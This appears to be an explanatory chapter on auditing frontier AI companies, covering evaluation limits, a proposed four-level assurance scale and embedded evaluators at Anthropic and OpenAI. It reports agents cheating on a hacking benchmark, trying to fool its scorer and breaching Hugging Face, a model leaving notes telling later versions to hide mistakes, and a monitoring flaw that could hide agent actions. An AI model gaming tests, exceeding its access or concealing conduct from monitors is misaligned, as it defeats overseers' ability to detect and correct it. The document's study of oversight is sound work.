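METR responded to the saturation of its test by writing a harder one in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

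These tasks again leave AI systems room to improve, and they are closer to real research. But they lose some of the time horizon's appeal because scoring them requires human judgment. A computer can check whether a program works, but people have to decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and others might disagree with METR's staff. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change but said much more work is needed.

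Developers can also measure how AI performs in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

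These rates are well below what METR's chart might suggest. A model with an 11-hour horizon should complete more than half of four-to-eight-hour tasks, yet OpenAI's agents, which presumably used models at least as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, completed about a third. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares 80% horizons based on benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that projections from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in real work at these companies, and that the gap is growing.

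Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's horizon as a forecast of performance at work, and METR says much the same. But his comparison doesn't show that progress is slow, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI's internal figures may even understate progress, because staff choose which tasks to give to agents and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. The figures are also limited because OpenAI made the measurements itself, and it describes the picture as partial.

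Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem in real work than in a test, because there is no test to recognise. Real work also provides the huge number of trials needed for the rule of three. A system that takes a million actions a day passes 30,000 in under an hour. But somebody has to notice the failures, and by then they have already involved real money or real patients. This evidence suits a gradual release, in which a company starts the system on low-stakes work and expands its use as the record grows. It can't justify the first release of a system whose first serious failure might be a disaster.

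Other researchers want to look inside the model. It calculates with large arrays of numbers, and they try to work out what patterns in those numbers represent. If they could reliably find the pattern that appears when a model believes it is being tested, they could check whether a good result depended on that belief, perhaps by suppressing the pattern and running the test again. They would first have to check the method on models whose beliefs they already know, much as a lie detector has to be tried on people known to be lying. A method that works on models deliberately trained to deceive may not work on one that learned to deceive on its own.

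An easier method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This text, known as the **chain of thought**, can reveal that a model planned to cheat even when its final answer looks fine. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought for its evaluation. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought. A model punished for writing down bad intentions might learn to act on them without writing them down.

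Even without that kind of training, the text is less useful when it is incomplete. A model may reach its answer partly through calculations that never appear in the written reasoning, and a reader has no simple way to tell what is missing. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reading its models' stated reasoning had become a less dependable way to monitor them.

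## A proposed scale of assurance for audits of AI companies

Few auditors get the deep access to an AI company's internal systems that METR thinks they need, so people who rely on an audit need to know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on the company's word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

The scale came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who thinks AI companies should not evaluate their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". It plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a large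 auditor. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover a staff of 14.

AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. No donor provides most of the money. The paper's more than 40 authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other groups that test AI models, which would probably gain income or influence if audits became common. That is a reason for caution about the paper's claim that the world needs more audits, but little reason to doubt its description of what audits can't do.

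### Why publishing information is not enough

Brundage and colleagues think an AI company can't produce well-placed trust just by publishing what it knows about its safety, because much of what matters is confidential for good reasons. For example, a company that explained exactly how its filters recognise a request for help with a dangerous virus would help people get past them. Much of the rest takes expertise to interpret, so seeing a company's training logs wouldn't help a hospital manager choose a model.

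Companies also choose what to disclose, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has softened or left out a bad result. The paper predicts that this problem will grow, partly because a company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where customers and academics can't test them.

An auditor can examine confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, but the public has to trust the auditor. O'Neill's question about what evidence people have of someone's honesty and competence applies to auditors too. Publication is not enough on its own, but it is still necessary, because an audit is only as useful as the claims and standards it is based on. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", an auditor who confirms this establishes almost nothing.

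### The four levels

An assurance level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are the authors' rough guesses, and the last column shows when, as of January 2026, they expected each level to be feasible.

| Level | Length | Cost | What the auditor still has to assume | Feasible |
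|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself is true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | The areas it sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
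| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company claims that its safeguards keep its model from helping with biological weapons. It has trained the model to refuse requests for such help, and a separate filter blocks any dangerous answers the model still gives.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system, mostly through an API, the connection that lets outside software send requests to the model. The auditor can try several versions and read the model's chain of thought. The auditor can also turn the filter off to find out whether the model contains dangerous information, then turn it on and try to extract that information. The company also provides some documents, a few interviews and signed statements about matters such as how it trained the model.

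If these attempts fail, the auditor could conclude that they found no way to get serious help past the safeguards in three weeks of testing through the API. This is useful evidence that a casual user would also fail, but the auditor doesn't know whether the public gets the version they tested, whether some customers have a weaker filter, or whether a more skilled attacker would succeed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, and considered it the best anyone had achieved when they wrote.

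At AAL-2, the auditor would rely mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It would get a partial view of the model's internal workings, samples of the training and testing logs, and records of decisions, and it would interview staff in several departments. It would repeat some of the company's own biological tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and would spend much longer attacking the safeguards. It would also compare statistical signatures to check that the model it tested is the one the public uses. This work should expose a company that reported only its best results or released a model without following its own approval process.

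A sample can still miss problems. Suppose the company runs 200 versions of its system for different customers, and the filter is off in four of them. An auditor who checks 20 versions at random has about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four. If the company leaves those four off the list the auditor samples from, the chance is zero.

At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system, process or decision. The auditor has the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, and sees internal messages about safety as staff write them. Automated monitoring should reveal if someone has weakened the filter. The auditor also tracks the company's computing power, so it could probably spot a large undisclosed training run. It could then conclude that the safeguards are running on every version of the model, apart from any exceptions it lists. A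 very suspicious outsider still would not rely on this conclusion when the stakes were highest, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company will take every opportunity to cheat. Several teams work independently and inspect buildings at short notice. The computers produce logs that reveal tampering and signed statements, called attestations, of the software they are running. Inspectors take some chips apart to look for hidden changes. Together, these measures could establish that the company is not secretly running even a small unfiltered copy of its model.

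Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance because the idea comes from arms control. If the United States and China agreed on minimum safety standards for AI, the proposed checks would have to convince each government that the other was complying, even if it expected the other to lie.

Even at AAL-4, an auditor could not fully establish that the safeguards block help with biological weapons. Higher levels make it much harder for the company to hide something, but they add much less evidence that the safeguards are strong enough. According to the paper that proposes the scale, unknown weaknesses in the best current techniques would remain a concern at AAL-3, and a state attacker might break into a system that hired experts could not. The rule of three doesn't help, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. The most an AAL-4 auditor could conclude is that the safeguards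 resisted the auditor's own attacks, that they are running everywhere, and that the company is not hiding exceptions.

Computer-security certification has long used graded levels too. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has seven, which run from basic functional testing to mathematical verification of a product's design. As with AALs, a higher level means a more thorough examination and not necessarily a safer product. The level concerns only thoroughness, because a separate document defines the product and the security claims to be examined. A higher AAL, by contrast, means an audit that is more thorough and also covers more of the company. This makes the scale simpler but leaves no obvious label for an extremely thorough audit of a single safeguard.

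Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with the "reasonable assurance" that financial auditors give about company accounts. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would therefore require more assurance than investors usually get today.

### Why the top levels were out of reach

In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is that an auditor has to know it has seen everything important. A large training run is hard to hide because it uses so much computing power, but somebody can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor also has to keep watching, because a complete finding may become incomplete within a day.

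The information that would reassure a suspicious outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptography may eventually ease this conflict. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a company could prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but these proofs still take too much computation to be practical on a large scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a testing method in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

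The field was still discussing foundations in May, when more than 100 researchers and engineers met to work out how to produce evidence about AI systems from training to deployment (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). The dates in the table also assumed that large investments would begin soon. Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4 in particular, because it requires secure hardware throughout a company and probably the cooperation of governments.

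### Auditing the company as well as its models

An auditor can be right about a model and still give a misleading impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", and an audit of the biological-weapons claim could easily lead to one. The auditor might test the public chatbot without learning that the company's own researchers use an unfiltered version. The company might lower the filter's sensitivity after the test. An attacker might split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and send them from several accounts. A thief might copy the model's weights and run it without any filter; at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

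Under the proposal, auditors would examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records may reveal an undisclosed training run, and interviews may reveal that managers pressed staff to approve a model before finishing its tests.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why the last of these matters. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the plane's parts. In an internal survey of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management, which tests of individual parts would not have revealed.

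*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) returned to the case for auditing organisations instead of single models. The case is strong, but a wider audit is harder to do well. Anka Reuel, one of the paper's authors, told NPR that evaluators introduce many more sources of variation as they move from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Two auditors who run the same test on the same model may get similar scores but disagree widely about whether a company has a good safety culture. A company-wide audit is therefore more useful if it reports its findings separately, so that a buyer can see that the evidence on the filter was strong and the finding on culture relied on judgement.

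### When a finding should lapse

Under the proposal, auditors would state which model version, safety settings and means of customer access each finding covers. A finding about the biological-weapons safeguards might hold for one version of the public chatbot with the filter at its current setting. If the company replaced the model, weakened the filter or gave the chatbot a new tool, the finding would lapse, or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it.

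The frequency of review would depend on how quickly the subject changes. Auditors might examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour for changes.

Letting audit findings expire when a company's systems change suits AI better than a fixed expiry date like the one on a web certificate, but nobody has agreed how big a change must be to count. If every change counted, a company that updates its software daily would lose its findings daily, but if only large changes counted, a series of small ones could add up to a different product while the old findings still stood.

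Someone also has to notice the change. Evaluators have found that AI providers sometimes switch to a compressed or weaker model without telling anyone when their computers are overloaded. Software can look for changes in a model's "fingerprint", a statistical pattern in its answers, but researchers know little about whether this would detect a change to a filter. An AAL-1 auditor would therefore depend mostly on the company to report changes, and a company that had just weakened its filter would have a reason not to report it.

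When a finding lapses, the people relying on it need to find out. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that would show each company's auditor and recent findings, updated as conditions change. A hospital would have to remember to check the tracker unless its software did so automatically, the way a browser checks for and rejects expired certificates.

### Checklists, missing standards and secrets

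Companies may learn to pass audits without becoming safer. The proposal cites Goodhart's law, which holds that people who must meet a target tend to pursue the target instead of what it was supposed to measure. To counter this, it would fix general goals and leave auditors free to choose their methods, attack systems as a real enemy would, and widen an audit when they find something suspicious. It also recommends an overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, that could have a second auditor repeat some of the work.

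This answer is only partly convincing. Financial auditors already use professional judgement and have had such an overseer for more than twenty years, yet the authors acknowledge that its inspectors still find box-ticking audits. Looser rules would also make it easier for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Repeating some of the work, as in Gujarat, is the most promising part of the plan, but the authors say that how well auditors agree when given the same evidence still needs to be measured.

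An honest audit may also fail to change a company's behavior. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will supply some of the pressure to change.

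The lack of an agreed standard is a more serious problem. The paper concedes that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists. For now, it would have auditors use companies' own policies, the law and industry best practice, with experts filling the gaps. But it also notes that companies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe their safeguards vaguely. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company had fully followed its policy, even if that policy allowed almost anything.

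The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations that AVERI helped to found, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It covers evaluators' independence, access and disclosures, among other things, but does not specify how safe a model must be. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard". *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the framework for assurance already exists but lacks the right content. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people often don't clearly describe what an audit should examine. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor asked a group of experts to advise on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

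Without such a standard, auditors can still check whether the filter was running on every version of a model, because that is a question of fact. But they can't say whether the filter is good enough until somebody decides what would count as failure, such as a team of five biologists getting past it within a month. The assurance levels don't help with that decision. A customer who sees "AAL-3" on a report could easily think the company had met a high standard of safety, when the auditor may only have confirmed with great confidence that it met a low one.

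Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with accountants, security testers and possible buyers. Auditors could work on company premises and company laptops, sign confidentiality agreements, and divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. This is a good answer at AAL-1 and AAL-2, because auditors can learn a lot without holding a copy of the model.

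The proposal is weaker at the higher levels. Penalizing an auditor would not undo the theft of a model's weights. Every additional person with access gives a spy another target, so AAL-3 audits could increase one of the risks they are supposed to measure. It would make sense to develop secure ways of inspecting models before giving many outsiders access to the weights.

Companies and their staff may also disagree about what staff can tell an outside evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three employees in 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. An auditor who depends on candid interviews will learn less if employees fear for their jobs, so an audit agreement needs to state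 what staff may disclose and protect them for disclosing it.

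## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to let outsiders examine unreleased models and talk to staff. An **embedded evaluator** is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. The exact level of access depends on the contract, and the two companies offered quite different terms.

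Outside testing was already common. OpenAI had given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had them test for abilities such as hacking and deception. Outsiders learn little from such tests about what happens inside the company, where the trouble started in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach and its investigators

OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that require breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden code. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on an internal OpenAI system on 8 July. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generates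 its codes, which let them cheat on any task.

The agents then mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to fool it. "Sacrificial" agents ended their own runs so the others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and designed an upload that made the company's server share unrelated files. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined this attack, most often to try to learn more about the scorer.

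OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the raw chain of thought, and arranged for them to talk with staff. They took no payment, though OpenAI paid for the AI models they used for the analysis.

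They could hardly have reviewed the transcripts without those models. Even if all three had read for eight hours a day for all six days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. In at least one case, an AI-written summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The evaluators also couldn't run their own tests on the unreleased model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

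The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators did not examine this activity or assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were effective. Their report provides strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but little evidence of whether OpenAI can prevent a repeat, which is what a customer would most want to know.

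METR had asked for something broader in July, when it called on AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated for root causes, according to The Decoder. It wanted to know what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training had produced them, and it wanted independent researchers to do or at least review this work.

### Two promises and an accord

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same pledge. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

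On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC observed that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or who they would report to. A company could apparently honour the accord by hiring almost any evaluator on almost any terms, so its contract with the evaluator matters far more than the accord.

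### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees got office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to CNA.

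METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

This agreement is the top tier of a system with three:

1. *Narrow reviews.* The evaluator investigates a limited question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
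2. *Wider information.* The evaluator learns more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge.
3. *Employee-like access.* The publication rights are similar to those in the second tier. By mid-October only METR had this access.

Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its review. It was also in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

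The companies agreed to these terms after hard bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the underlying difficulty was that a company's most valuable secrets may also be evidence about its models' risks.

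The ban on access to model architecture could cause this problem. Suppose Anthropic designed a model that did more of its reasoning internally and wrote less of it down. Anyone who relied on the written chain of thought to catch misconduct would want to know. METR's staff might notice that the text had become less informative, or hear about the change from a colleague, but they would have no right to look at the design, and Anthropic could redact any description of it. Most questions about Anthropic's conduct don't depend on the model's architecture, but some of the important ones might.

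### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations and doesn't charge the companies it evaluates, though it also uses their free computing credits for its own research. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC.

Anthropic's other main partner is Accenture, a consulting and technology company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Claude's safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

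This is a plain case of "auditee pays", with an extra commercial tie. Accenture has a customer's interest in Claude being dependable, but an evaluator that has built much of its work around a product will be reluctant to publish that the product is unsafe. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in the announcement, saying that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation and that "long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". A pool would resemble the common fund that paid auditors in Gujarat, but those auditors also got their assignments at random. If Anthropic still chose Accenture, pooled money would remove only part of Accenture's reason to please Anthropic.

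METR declines payment but still isn't fully independent, because its work depends on access that the companies can withdraw. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor who published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

In May, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. Both sides behaved as one would hope, and this is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and still get access. But it is only one case, and the criticism concerned the quality of an argument rather than, for example,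 a reason to delay a profitable model.

### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Each organisation gets the resources it needs for its assessment.

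ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the work is divided. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. METR will examine misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

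Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

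The most detailed terms are those of Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
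3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is reassuring only if OpenAI's monitors would have caught one. Like all such tests, those behind the second claim are limited because a model may behave better when it recognises one. Apollo could therefore find support for the first three claims and still leave OpenAI with little assurance if it found the fourth to be false. Apollo also has a specific reason to look closely at training. In *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, the Russian technology site The Geek reports that OpenAI found instructions GPT-5.6 Sol had left during training, telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

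Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the rest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
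| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
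| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, including unfavourable findings |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

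The rule is reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it gives OpenAI the most control where written evidence is missing, and missing records may be a sign of the problem Apollo is looking for. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not whether it was a two-week gap in monitoring or a minor complaint. Frequent refusals would start to look bad, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

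### The dismissals and the narrowed promise

OpenAI dismissed the three employees in October, while it was still negotiating these contracts. All three had worked on safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, attributed the dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

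OpenAI disputed their account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the two accounts are partly compatible. If the dismissed employee told an evaluator more than company policy allowed, he broke the policy and also lost his job over how he dealt with evaluators. Whether the dismissal was fair would then depend on what he disclosed and whether the evaluator needed it, which neither side has made public.

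The dismissals may affect the evaluations no matter who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to him or third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear he describes is easy to believe.

When OpenAI announced its programme a month later, critics focused on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging system. She argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

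OpenAI replied, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that there was a process for getting official statements about things they had heard informally.

That answers some of the criticism of the programme, but what OpenAI offered in November still wasn't the employee-like access Altman had promised. An employee can normally talk to a colleague without first telling the company. Mowshowitz agreed, and noted that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's pledge. He still welcomed it, because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the evaluators were credible. OpenAI was under some pressure, though. ITPro reports that California sued the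 company the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Bank examiners and teams of six

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is a good illustration of why access to the building helps, since someone on site can follow up an odd remark or a strange result the same afternoon instead of waiting for the company to prepare a report.

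METR has less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. An examiner works for a regulator, so the bank can't choose its examiner or refuse to let one in, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it found that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell Anthropic's managers and publish the finding, but somebody else would have to act. METR is freer than an examiner to publish what it finds, because bank regulators generally keep their examiners' findings confidential.

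Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison also fails on staffing. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with employee-level access. He has seen security audits in which two people found real faults in the areas they had time to reach and nobody checked the rest. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was delighted by the same announcement and called it the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

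Krell is right that six people can't vouch for a whole company, but they can do a good job on a few questions, which is an argument for OpenAI's narrow scope. Six people with four months and four claims have a realistic workload, while METR's six have a whole company's risks, incidents and practices to choose from. But a company can use a narrow scope to steer evaluators away from problems, as when the Hugging Face investigators could not examine the safeguards. Evaluators would do better to choose a few questions themselves after looking around, which METR can do at Anthropic and, within a single training run, at OpenAI.

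Experts also told Reuters that they doubted the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them. Both companies could reply that no public body was ready to choose for them, and that they picked respected critics when they could have picked friendlier evaluators. The companies deserve credit for those choices, but that wouldn't protect an evaluator's independence if a company came to regret choosing it. OpenAI, for example, can decide not to ask Apollo back when its four months end.

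### Which assurance level these arrangements approach

METR's role at Anthropic is closest to AAL-2, the second of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. At that level, an auditor gathers most of the evidence itself. METR's work inside the company's systems resembles AAL-3 in some ways, but METR can't see the architecture, and six people could not monitor a whole company for years, as AAL-3 requires.

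OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo will get the kinds of evidence that belong to AAL-2, such as training data and checkpoints, but OpenAI selects much of the material and approves the employees. Apollo might never know if OpenAI left out an awkward checkpoint, so its conclusions will depend partly on OpenAI's honesty. METR's study of the large training run could reach AAL-2 for that run alone, because METR decides what to search for and samples the records itself. SecureBio's review of one chapter that Anthropic wrote is AAL-1 at most.

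All of these placements are generous in one respect, because embedded evaluators are for now closer to investigators than to auditors. An audit checks a company against a standard, and Anthropic itself says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

### What evaluators have published

The main reports published by early November came from work that began before the new agreements. One covered a pilot at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research each embedded one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched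 the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

Two people found these faults in three weeks, so even a tiny team can be useful. The terms were strict. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI both improve on that last term.

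On 5 November, METR published a larger report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

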